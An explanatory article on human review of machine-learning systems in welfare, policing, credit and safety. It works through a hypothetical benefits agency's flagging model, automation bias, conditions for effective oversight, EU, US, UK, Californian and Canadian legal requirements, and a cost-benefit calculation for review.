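# Human review of deployed machine-learning systems that affect rights or safety

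## What human review of an automated system is

Human review of an automated system is the work of people, called reviewers, whom an organisation assigns to check, correct, stop or reverse the system's outputs. An output is the score, flag, recommendation, drafted letter or action (such as braking a car) that the system produces for one case. Welfare offices, police forces, banks, hospitals and vehicle makers all use human review, partly because the law often requires it and partly because nobody can build a machine-learning system that makes no mistakes. In a 1983 paper on industrial automation, Lisanne Bainbridge described an awkward feature of this arrangement: organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes her paper. It was published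 by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

### From a case to a flag

A hypothetical benefits agency wants to find the claims it is overpaying. Its staff start with old claims that investigators have already settled, so they know which ones the agency overpaid. They turn each claim into a row of numbers: declared income, number of children, weeks since the last change of address, and the gap between the declared wage and the wage the employer reported. A training program then adjusts a set of weights until the weighted sum of those numbers is high for most overpaid claims and low for most others. The result is a trained model. Larger models work on the same principle, with many more weights and many intermediate sums.

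For a new claim, the model computes the same sum and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the claim resembles old claims that turned out to be overpaid. It is not a finding about this household, because the model has no information about the household beyond the row of numbers.

The agency then picks a threshold and flags every claim that scores above it. Each month the model screens 10,000 claims and flags 600 for suspension. Of these, 360 are true overpayments and 240 are false positives, or claims flagged by mistake. A false negative is an overpayment that scores below the threshold and so is among the 9,400 unflagged claims. The agency cannot count false negatives unless someone reviews those claims.

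Lowering the threshold finds more overpayments but wrongly suspends more people, and raising it does the reverse. No setting removes both errors unless the model separates the two groups perfectly. The agency therefore has to choose which error it would rather make, a choice that training the model does not settle. The reported error rate also depends on the denominator. The agency could truthfully report that it wrongly flags 2.4% of all claims, even though 40% of its flags are mistakes.

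### Advice and decision

The agency can let the flag suspend the payment, which is an automated decision, or pass the flag to a caseworker who decides, which is decision support. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a judge who sees a score for the risk of reoffending but must still weigh it against the law, the facts of the case and her own impressions before deciding on parole.

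In practice, the line between advising and deciding is less firm. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS uses Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for this, and recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding on its own. That seems prudent, though frequent agreement proves little by itself, because officers should agree with correct outputs and deference can be detected only where the output was wrong.

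### When the reviewer comes in

Human reviewers can check an output before it takes effect or after the affected person objects, monitor a system while it runs continuously, or periodically review its results as a whole.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply mainly to the first two of these, and writers use them loosely. Baum and Laux offer the clearest distinction. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default that they can prevent or change. Two offices may have the same screen, claims and caseworker and still differ in this way, which becomes clear when the caseworker is off sick. She was in the loop if suspension letters pile up unsigned, and on the loop if they go out after two days because nobody vetoed them.

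Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for the switch. On their view, someone who must click "approve" before anything happens is a component of the process, and clicking does not make them an overseer. Other lawyers define oversight more broadly. In Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg counts approval of outputs among the kinds of involvement that serve the aims of oversight. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Both positions are consistent with the point that matters to the benefits agency, which is that requiring a signature guarantees only that someone signs.

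When a system runs continuously, the reviewer watches a stream of events and steps in when something looks wrong. For example, a safety operator might monitor a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. This only works if a person can react in time. An automatic emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to correct, so people can influence it only by setting the trigger distance beforehand and revising it later.

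Review after an objection starts from a decision that already binds someone, and it covers only the decisions people object to. If 30 of the 240 wrongly flagged claimants object, the reviewer never sees the other 210 mistakes, however careful she is.

In the last form of review, people examine many outputs together. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read logs of conversations between students and an AI system and give structured feedback on the answers. This review comes too late to change the logged conversations, but it can improve later ones. It also reveals faults that are not visible in any single case. For example, a caseworker who opens one file at a time will not notice if a model flags single parents twice as often as couples with the same finances.

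*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest but slowest control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Monitoring exceptions preserves the system's speed but depends on sustained vigilance, which people are bad at. Reviewing aggregate results scales well but finds harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision only when it exceeds some value or affects vulnerable groups.

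Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace how human review has expanded from checking one prediction or risk score, to judging long generated texts with no single right answer, to following an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself. Users of agents often face repeated permission requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

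### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong output, or to miss what the system fails to flag. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the 1990s, Skitka distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive without checking it against other information or despite contrary information, from omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the aid did not detect it. In her simulated flight task, students with an imperfect aid missed on average 2.44 of six events that the aid also missed, against 0.18 for students without an aid, and followed 3.92 of six wrong directives. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from earlier studies that complacency, a closely related decline in attention, affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

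At the benefits agency, a caseworker who confirms one of the 240 mistaken flags commits the first kind of error. The second kind concerns overpayments among the 9,400 unflagged claims. Reviewers cannot correct these overpayments if the agency sends them only the flagged files.

Two numbers measure how well reviewers handle the flags. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they correct, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs that they wrongly overturn. A third figure, the override rate, is the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly. Many organisations would find it easier to count, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose one team of caseworkers overturns 144 of the 240 mistaken flags and 36 of the 360 correct ones. Its catch rate is 60%, its false override rate is 10%, and its override rate is 180 out of 600, or 30%. A second team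 never reads the files and overturns 180 flags at random. On average, that would be 72 mistaken flags and 108 correct ones, so all three of its rates would be 30%. The first team leaves 96 claimants wrongly suspended and the second leaves about 168, but a manager who looks only at the override rate cannot tell the teams apart.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of monitoring as signal detection: the reviewer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to intervene. The reviewer therefore has a threshold of her own. If she lowers it, she tends to catch more mistaken flags but also to release more true overpayments. To catch more mistakes without that side effect, she needs better cues, such as the payslip behind a disputed income figure, or more skill in reading them.

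Some mistakes cluster around edge cases or failure modes. An edge case is unlike most of the cases on which engineers built or tested the system. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, a combination that the EDPS says was underrepresented in the training data. Its welfare examples are claimants whose records contradict each other or whose hardship appears in no document. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, with an identifiable cause. If the agency's model counts a single payment of back wages as regular income, it will wrongly flag one claimant after another for the same reason. Reviewers who know the cause of a failure mode can look for it, but they may not know what to look for in an edge case because nobody has seen a similar one before.

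### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. From this they derive four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The cases below come from the EDPS briefing, and most involve more than one problem.

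Causal power means that the reviewer can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Polish job centres had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that governed how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

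Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it. Seeing a system's score does not by itself provide that knowledge, as the use of EPV-R in the Basque Country suggests. Police officers and judges there reportedly often lacked the training to interpret this scale, which estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and in some cases they followed its result uncritically.

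Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The US accident investigators faulted Uber as well as the driver, because the company had done too little to ensure that she kept watching the road. Sterz and colleagues argue more generally that oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot help losing focus.

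A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give due weight to the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS classifies this as a problem of intentions. It could also be called a failure of management, because managers set the targets and an employee with good intentions would have had to work against them every day.

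Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as matters of degree and deliberately do not say how much of each is enough, so the list cannot serve as a pass-or-fail test. On their account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A caseworker who lacked the power to stop a suspension, or could not have known that it was wrong, is therefore not to blame for it, even if she signed the letter.

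Meaningful review, the opposite of a formal sign-off, meets these demands in practice and is done by someone with the evidence, competence, time and authority to change the outcome.

### Oversight as an organised activity

The four conditions describe a single reviewer. Gaube and colleagues, whose fields include computer science, psychology and law, also consider the organisation. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it, often within a structure that divides the work among several roles. The group judges oversight's effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

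"Deliberate" excludes the colleague who happens to notice something odd; somebody must assign the role and train the person who fills it. The last part of the definition is the most demanding, because an agency cannot meet it by pointing to a name on an organisation chart. It has to know how much harm would have occurred without the reviewers. (The definition builds openly on Sterz and colleagues, and Baum and Langer signed both papers, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.)

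The framework separates a task layer, where people and the system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in. One person can belong to both. In the group's hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans and a radiologist reads the scans with its help. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers monitor the tool's performance for drift.

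Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further into at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At the benefits agency, the caseworker who reads a flagged file before the payment stops provides real-time oversight. An analyst who notices that back wages account for many of the 240 mistakes, and has the model corrected, provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who can order the agency to stop using the model provides compliance oversight. The caseworker may well be the first to suspect the problem with back wages, but she cannot repair the model, so the agency needs a way for her to report it to the analyst.

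Dividing the work also creates a risk that no one will take responsibility. When the group tried its template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, it found two formally appointed overseers whose duties were so unclear that neither might do so.

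## When the law requires a person to review

Laws on automated decisions treat human review either as a duty or as grounds for exemption from their strictest provisions. Under the EU's AI Act and the US government's rules for its own agencies, strict duties, including human oversight, depend on what a system is used for, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt it. The strictest provisions of European data protection law and California's privacy rules cover only decisions that no person has really made, so an organisation with a genuine reviewer is exempt from them. This exemption gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do, and it is why courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as genuine review.

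Most of these laws distinguish the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses it. A deployer can work through most of the rules by asking whether the law lists its use, how much the output influences the decision, and what the reviewer must be able to do.

### Is the use on a list?

The AI Act sets its strictest duties, short of a ban, for high-risk systems. Many systems are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, policing, border control, the courts, and essential services such as credit and public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that already need an independent safety assessment. Most of the Act, including its article on human oversight, does not apply directly to some products, including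 cars and, since July 2026, machinery. Any duty to have a person supervise warehouse robots must therefore come mainly from machinery law.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the provider's intended use as the only relevant test for whether a system is high-risk under Annex III. Under the guidelines, human involvement "has no effect" on the classification because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Data Protection Report's legal commentary *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) also states that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

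The provider decides whether a system is high-risk, and market surveillance authorities supervise that decision. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. The European Commission warns that a deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or repurposing a general tool for a use the law lists as high-risk. A company that builds an agent to sift CVs may therefore take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

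These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Until then, a deployer should treat the examples only as good evidence of how regulators will read the law.

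US federal agencies work from a different list. Their current rules are in a 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21. It names fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the movement of vehicles that could seriously injure someone, risk assessments of individuals by police, decisions on continued eligibility for benefits, and the detection of fraud against government services. An agency that thinks one of its systems in these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to its Chief AI Officer, the official responsible for its use of AI, and publish a summary. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or state governments.

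Other regimes have shorter lists or none. California's rules cover "significant decisions" by businesses about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart use a single test, whether a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires officials to fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels.

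### How much does the output drive the decision?

A use on the EU list can still avoid the high-risk class. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider exempt a system that does one of four modest jobs:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
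- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. It never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability or economic situation. A provider also cannot split one system into harmless-looking modules and exempt each of them, because the European Commission considers their combined effect on the decision. The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

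In the Commission's welfare examples, a tool that translates a claimant's application can qualify for exemption, as can a chatbot that tells a case handler the claimant's age. A chatbot that answers legal questions about whether the claimant is eligible can't qualify, because its answers shape the decision. The Commission would treat a system that flags applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a case handler then decides whether there was fraud, because the flag alone can expose the claimant to scrutiny, delay or suspension.

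The Commission's example of a tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits is less convincing. The Commission would exempt the tool because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But she may read only the summary, and if it leaves out a diagnosis, it will influence the outcome as much as any legal answer from a chatbot. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own position that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement, which counts only as evidence that the system's task is minor.

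Software that monitors reviewers can be subject to the same rules. An agency may use an exempt tool to compare officials' completed eligibility checks with past practice for quality assurance. If the tool also evaluates the officials, it can lose the exemption, because evaluating them may also be profiling. For this reason, the Commission concludes that the exemption does not cover a hiring tool that looks for unusual recruitment decisions and also assesses the recruiters' personal characteristics.

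M-25-21 has a looser test. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, so an output can qualify as one principal basis among several. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but AI that forms part of a process in a listed category doesn't meet the definition if its output isn't a principal basis for what the agency does. The memo gives no measure for deciding whether an output is a principal basis. Its list of presumed high-impact categories is of limited help, because it applies only to AI that already serves as one.

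M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued in March 2024. M-24-10 divided regulated systems into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. It also used the idea of a principal basis, so merging the two classes probably changed the duties more than the coverage. Under M-24-10, agencies using rights-impacting AI had to notify people harmed by a decision and, where practicable, let them opt out in favour of a human alternative. Neither duty is among the seven minimum practices in M-25-21.

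The GDPR regulates the decision, whatever kind of system produced it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If "solely" were read literally, an organisation could avoid the article by having someone click a button to approve each decision.

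The Court of Justice closed part of that loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency that understood the score would owe the applicant no explanation under these rules, and the bank would be unable to give one.

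The judgment concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it does not automatically settle how the law treats a caseworker who relies on a flag from her own agency's model. Still, it would be strange if the same degree of reliance had no legal significance just because the model and the caseworker belonged to the same agency.

### What must the reviewer be able to do?

The AI Act's requirements for oversight are mostly requirements on the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the Act's oversight article as it stood on 27 July 2026, contains five abilities that a high-risk system must give the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

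1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The first and third abilities correspond roughly to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. The article covers self-control much less, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still give in to it, and it doesn't address the reviewer's intentions. It also doesn't mention time, so a caseworker with two minutes for each file could formally have all five abilities.

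The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A reviewer with too many files would probably appeal to the word "support", though the Act sets no limit on caseload.

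Article 14 requires oversight commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output. A provider might comply with monitoring and a stop button. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption removes the second check for some of the people who need it most.

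M-25-21 describes the reviewer's powers in less detail. Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", but M-25-21 does not define "suitable". When practicable, the AI must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. According to a footnote, it would not be practicable to require a person to approve the activation of safety mechanisms that must act immediately, but the agency must still work out who is accountable for them and how to oversee them.

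The memorandum is firmer on training. Operators need sufficient and periodic training and assessment so that they can interpret and act on the system's output and manage its risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and an agency may adapt an existing appeals process for this purpose.

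These duties have several exceptions. A Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and cannot delegate the power to grant waivers. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are small and short, the officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable.

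Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. OMB can ask to see the documents, but the public has to rely mainly on each agency's annual inventory of AI uses and its published summaries of waivers and of decisions that a system is not high-impact after all. A claimant cannot sue to enforce the memorandum, because it governs only the agencies' conduct and creates no rights for the public.

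### What makes review genuine?

Data protection authorities addressed token review well before the AI Act. The EU's Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, advised in its 2018 guidelines on the GDPR that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Later definitions in other countries include much the same elements.

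The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea to ride-hailing companies in April 2023. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. In a parallel case, it ordered Ola, a competitor, to give drivers information about its automated decisions, including its use of a score for the probability of fraud. Given the Uber ruling, any organisation that relies on its reviewers to stay outside Article 22 should keep evidence of who they were, what they knew and what they examined.

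The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR about such decisions. Organisations may automate significant decisions that don't involve sensitive data such as health records if they inform people, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

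The statute largely leaves the regulator to interpret "meaningful". In AI guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office asks reviewers to weigh the recommendation, consider all the input data and take other factors into account. The Office also says their training should cover how the system works, when and why it may mislead, how to maintain a healthy scepticism towards it, and how to explain why they accepted or rejected its output.

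California's privacy regulator has written the definition of human involvement that is easiest to check. Its rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because the business uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision. The team of caseworkers that overturned flags without reading the files would not meet the second requirement. The definition does not require a minimum time per case or proof that reviewers ever correct anything. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

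Colorado's AI Act of 2024 provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but in 2025 the legislature postponed the whole law to 30 June 2026. Deployers there should therefore check the statute currently in force before relying on any summary of the 2024 text.

Canada's directive focuses more on when a person must be involved than on what counts as genuine involvement. At impact levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are severe and hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision. Training requirements also increase with the impact level. Level II requires documentation on the system's design, level III requires completed courses, and level IV requires recurring courses and a means of verifying attendance. This graduated approach is attractive for an organisation with few reviewers, but it depends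 on honest answers to the questionnaire that determines the impact level.

### When do the EU duties begin?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product legislation. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers did not tie these dates to the publication of technical standards, so companies should not plan on a further extension.

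The Act will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. That is right for new systems, but an old welfare algorithm may have until 2030.

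The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy. The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, sufficient literacy among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development" of literacy, taking account of people's experience and where the organisation will use the system, but they need not guarantee any individual's level. The Future of Life Institute's copy contains no amendment to Article 14 or Article 26. Lawmakers have thus weakened the general training duty, which already applies, and kept the stricter one for overseers of high-risk systems, which does not apply yet.

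### The benefits agency under each regime

Suppose first that the benefits agency is in an EU country. It is both provider and deployer because it built the model and uses it. The model evaluates individual claimants to find those who may have received too much, which is close to the Commission's example of fraud flagging. Using personal data to predict something about claimants is also profiling, so the Article 6(3) exemption is unavailable. The system is high-risk whether the flag suspends the payment or goes to a caseworker first. If the agency puts the system into service before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards, the agency has until 2 August 2030 to meet the oversight duties.

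The GDPR already applies. If the agency lets the model suspend all 600 flagged claims automatically, it will normally need a law that authorises this and provides safeguards. If caseworkers decide, the agency needs to be able to show that they really do. If they confirmed 590 of the 600 flags, they would catch at most ten of the 240 mistaken ones, about 4%, and leave at least 230 households wrongly suspended. The agency would then have trouble arguing that its staff did more than pass on the model's decisions.

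If the agency were a US federal body, its use of the model would fall in a category that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, provided that the flag is a principal basis for suspension. The flag clearly is one if caseworkers see only the score. If they obtain payslips and base their decision on them, the agency could argue that the payslips are the basis and the flag merely selected the file. I expect a careful Chief AI Officer would reject this argument where claimants lose money during the check, because the flag has already affected them before anyone opens a payslip. The agency would have to train caseworkers on this particular model, including its trouble with back wages.

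A Canadian department might place the same model at level II if wrongful suspensions were brief and easily reversed, and at level III if they caused people to lose their homes. The directive would require a human decision only at level III. In the UK, the agency would have to assess whether its caseworkers were meaningfully involved and, if they were not, provide the statutory safeguards. California's rules would not apply to a public agency, but they could apply to a lender that used a similar model to refuse loans.

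| Regime | Trigger | Main duty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Listed use, unless exempt; profiling rules out exemption | Design for the five abilities; assign competent overseers with authority and support | Necessary training for overseers; separate duty to support staff literacy |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decision based solely on automated processing | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies, with safeguards | None specified |
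| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | Suitable oversight, fail-safe where practicable, human review and appeal when appropriate | Periodic and specific to the system |
| UK, Act of 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | None in the Act; regulator's guidance describes the content |
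| California, businesses | Significant decision without human involvement as defined | Notice, access to information and an opt-out, with exceptions | Reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output |
| Canada, federal departments | Impact level from I to IV | Human final decision at levels III and IV | Documentation at II, courses at III, recurring and verified courses at IV |

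## Deciding whether review will reduce harm

The law may require a human reviewer even when review does no good. Some countries require a benefits agency to have a caseworker oversee its model's flags, while others let the agency decide. In either case, the agency should find out whether a caseworker would leave people better off than the model alone would. It can estimate much of this before it assigns anyone.

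### Which mistakes a person can catch

Reviewers can catch an error only if they can get evidence that reveals it. If a model treats a single payment of back wages as regular income, the payslip will usually show the error, but a caseworker who sees only the score has nothing to check it against. For some outputs, the evidence does not exist yet. A reoffending score predicts what someone will do over the next few years, so nothing in the file at the hearing can show whether it is right. A judge can still check that the listed convictions belong to the defendant. Review of predictions is therefore better at finding wrong inputs than wrong forecasts. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, adds that people find it hard to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, and that this becomes harder as systems improve.

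The reviewer also needs time. At half an hour per file, 600 flags a month take 300 hours, or roughly two full-time caseworkers. If the agency assigns only one, she has fifteen minutes per file, which may not be enough to ring an employer. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Ben Green, a professor there, gives large caseloads and tight schedules as one reason human oversight of algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection sometimes fails.

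Even with enough time, a reviewer adds little unless she knows something the model doesn't. In-Mind gives the hypothetical example of a hospital system, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors manage 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, each of whom either has a disease or doesn't, and that DocBot and the doctor make mistakes independently. DocBot is wrong about 100 patients, and the doctor diagnoses 80 of them correctly. DocBot is right about the other 900, but the doctor disagrees with it about 180 of them. She is therefore right in 80 of their 260 disagreements, or 31%. If she overrides DocBot whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

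Her position is worse if the two tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both are reading the same blurred scan. If she is right about only 20 of DocBot's 100 errors and her overall accuracy is still 80%, she is right in 20 of 140 disagreements, or 14%. To improve on DocBot, she has to recognise the disagreements in which she is right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a mathematical model that includes the accuracy of the person and of the AI, the correlation between their errors, and how well each one's confidence predicts whether they are right. By these measures, a caseworker who looks at the same row of numbers as the AI is in a weak position, but she would be in a much stronger one if she could telephone the claimant.

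Finally, the mistake has to be worse, or harder to undo, than the delay that review causes. This favours review before an agency suspends benefits, because a family evicted after a wrongful suspension doesn't get its home back when the agency repays the money, while the agency can often recover two more weeks of overpayment. A bank that suspects card fraud may reasonably freeze the card first and review afterwards, because the thief can empty the account in minutes and the bank can lift a mistaken freeze with one phone call.

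### The calculation

An organisation can combine these considerations in one formula, which compares review with letting the system act on every output:

**net benefit = (wrong outputs × catch rate × harm avoided) − (right outputs × false override rate × cost of losing them) − (cases × cost of review)**

The following prices are invented. Each wrongful suspension does £1,000 of harm, each true overpayment that a caseworker releases by mistake costs £400, and each review costs £20. The caseworkers wrongly overturn 10% of the correct flags.

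If reviewers catch half of the 240 mistaken flags, they prevent 120 wrongful suspensions, worth £120,000 a month. They also release 36 of the 360 true overpayments, which costs £14,400, and the 600 reviews cost £12,000. The net benefit is £93,600 a month. If reviewers catch only 10% of the mistakes, the value of the prevented suspensions falls to £24,000, the costs stay the same, and the agency loses £2,400 a month. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 11%.

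Review can reduce harm even when it makes decisions less accurate. In the second case, the caseworkers correct 24 errors and introduce 36, so the total rises from 240 to 252. The agency still saves £9,600, not counting the cost of the reviews, because a wrongful suspension costs two and a half times as much as a lost overpayment.

The formula leaves out delay. Suppose each overpaid claim costs the agency £25 a week and files wait two weeks for a caseworker. The 324 overpayments she correctly confirms then cost an extra £16,200, which reduces the net benefit at a 50% catch rate to £77,400.

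The choice of baseline matters even more. The formula compares review with automatically suspending all 600 claims, but the agency could also ignore the flags. That would spare 240 households £1,000 each and miss 360 overpayments of £400 each, for a gain of £96,000 over automatic suspension. Review with a 50% catch rate gains only £93,600, which leaves the agency £2,400 a month worse off than if it didn't use the model. Setting delay aside, reviewers have to catch more than 51% of the mistakes for the model to be worth using.

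The team that overturns 30% of flags at random, without reading any files, still produces a net benefit of £16,800, because at these prices the average flag does more harm than good. A positive net benefit therefore does not prove that reviewers are judging the files well.

Different prices would change the answer. If a wrongful suspension did only £300 of harm, the reviewers would need a catch rate of about 37% to do better than automatic suspension, and the agency would lose £72,000 a month by ignoring the flags. An agency should test a range of prices and be suspicious of a plan that works at only one of them. It should also ask who bears each cost, since the £1,000 falls on a household that may have no savings, while the £400 falls on a public budget.

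### Do people and AI do better together?

The catch rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Experiments can't determine it for a particular office, but they suggest when it is likely to be high.

The best-known synthesis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers an earlier generation of systems. It combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of the results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

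The average combines two opposite effects. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the agency's caseworkers would.

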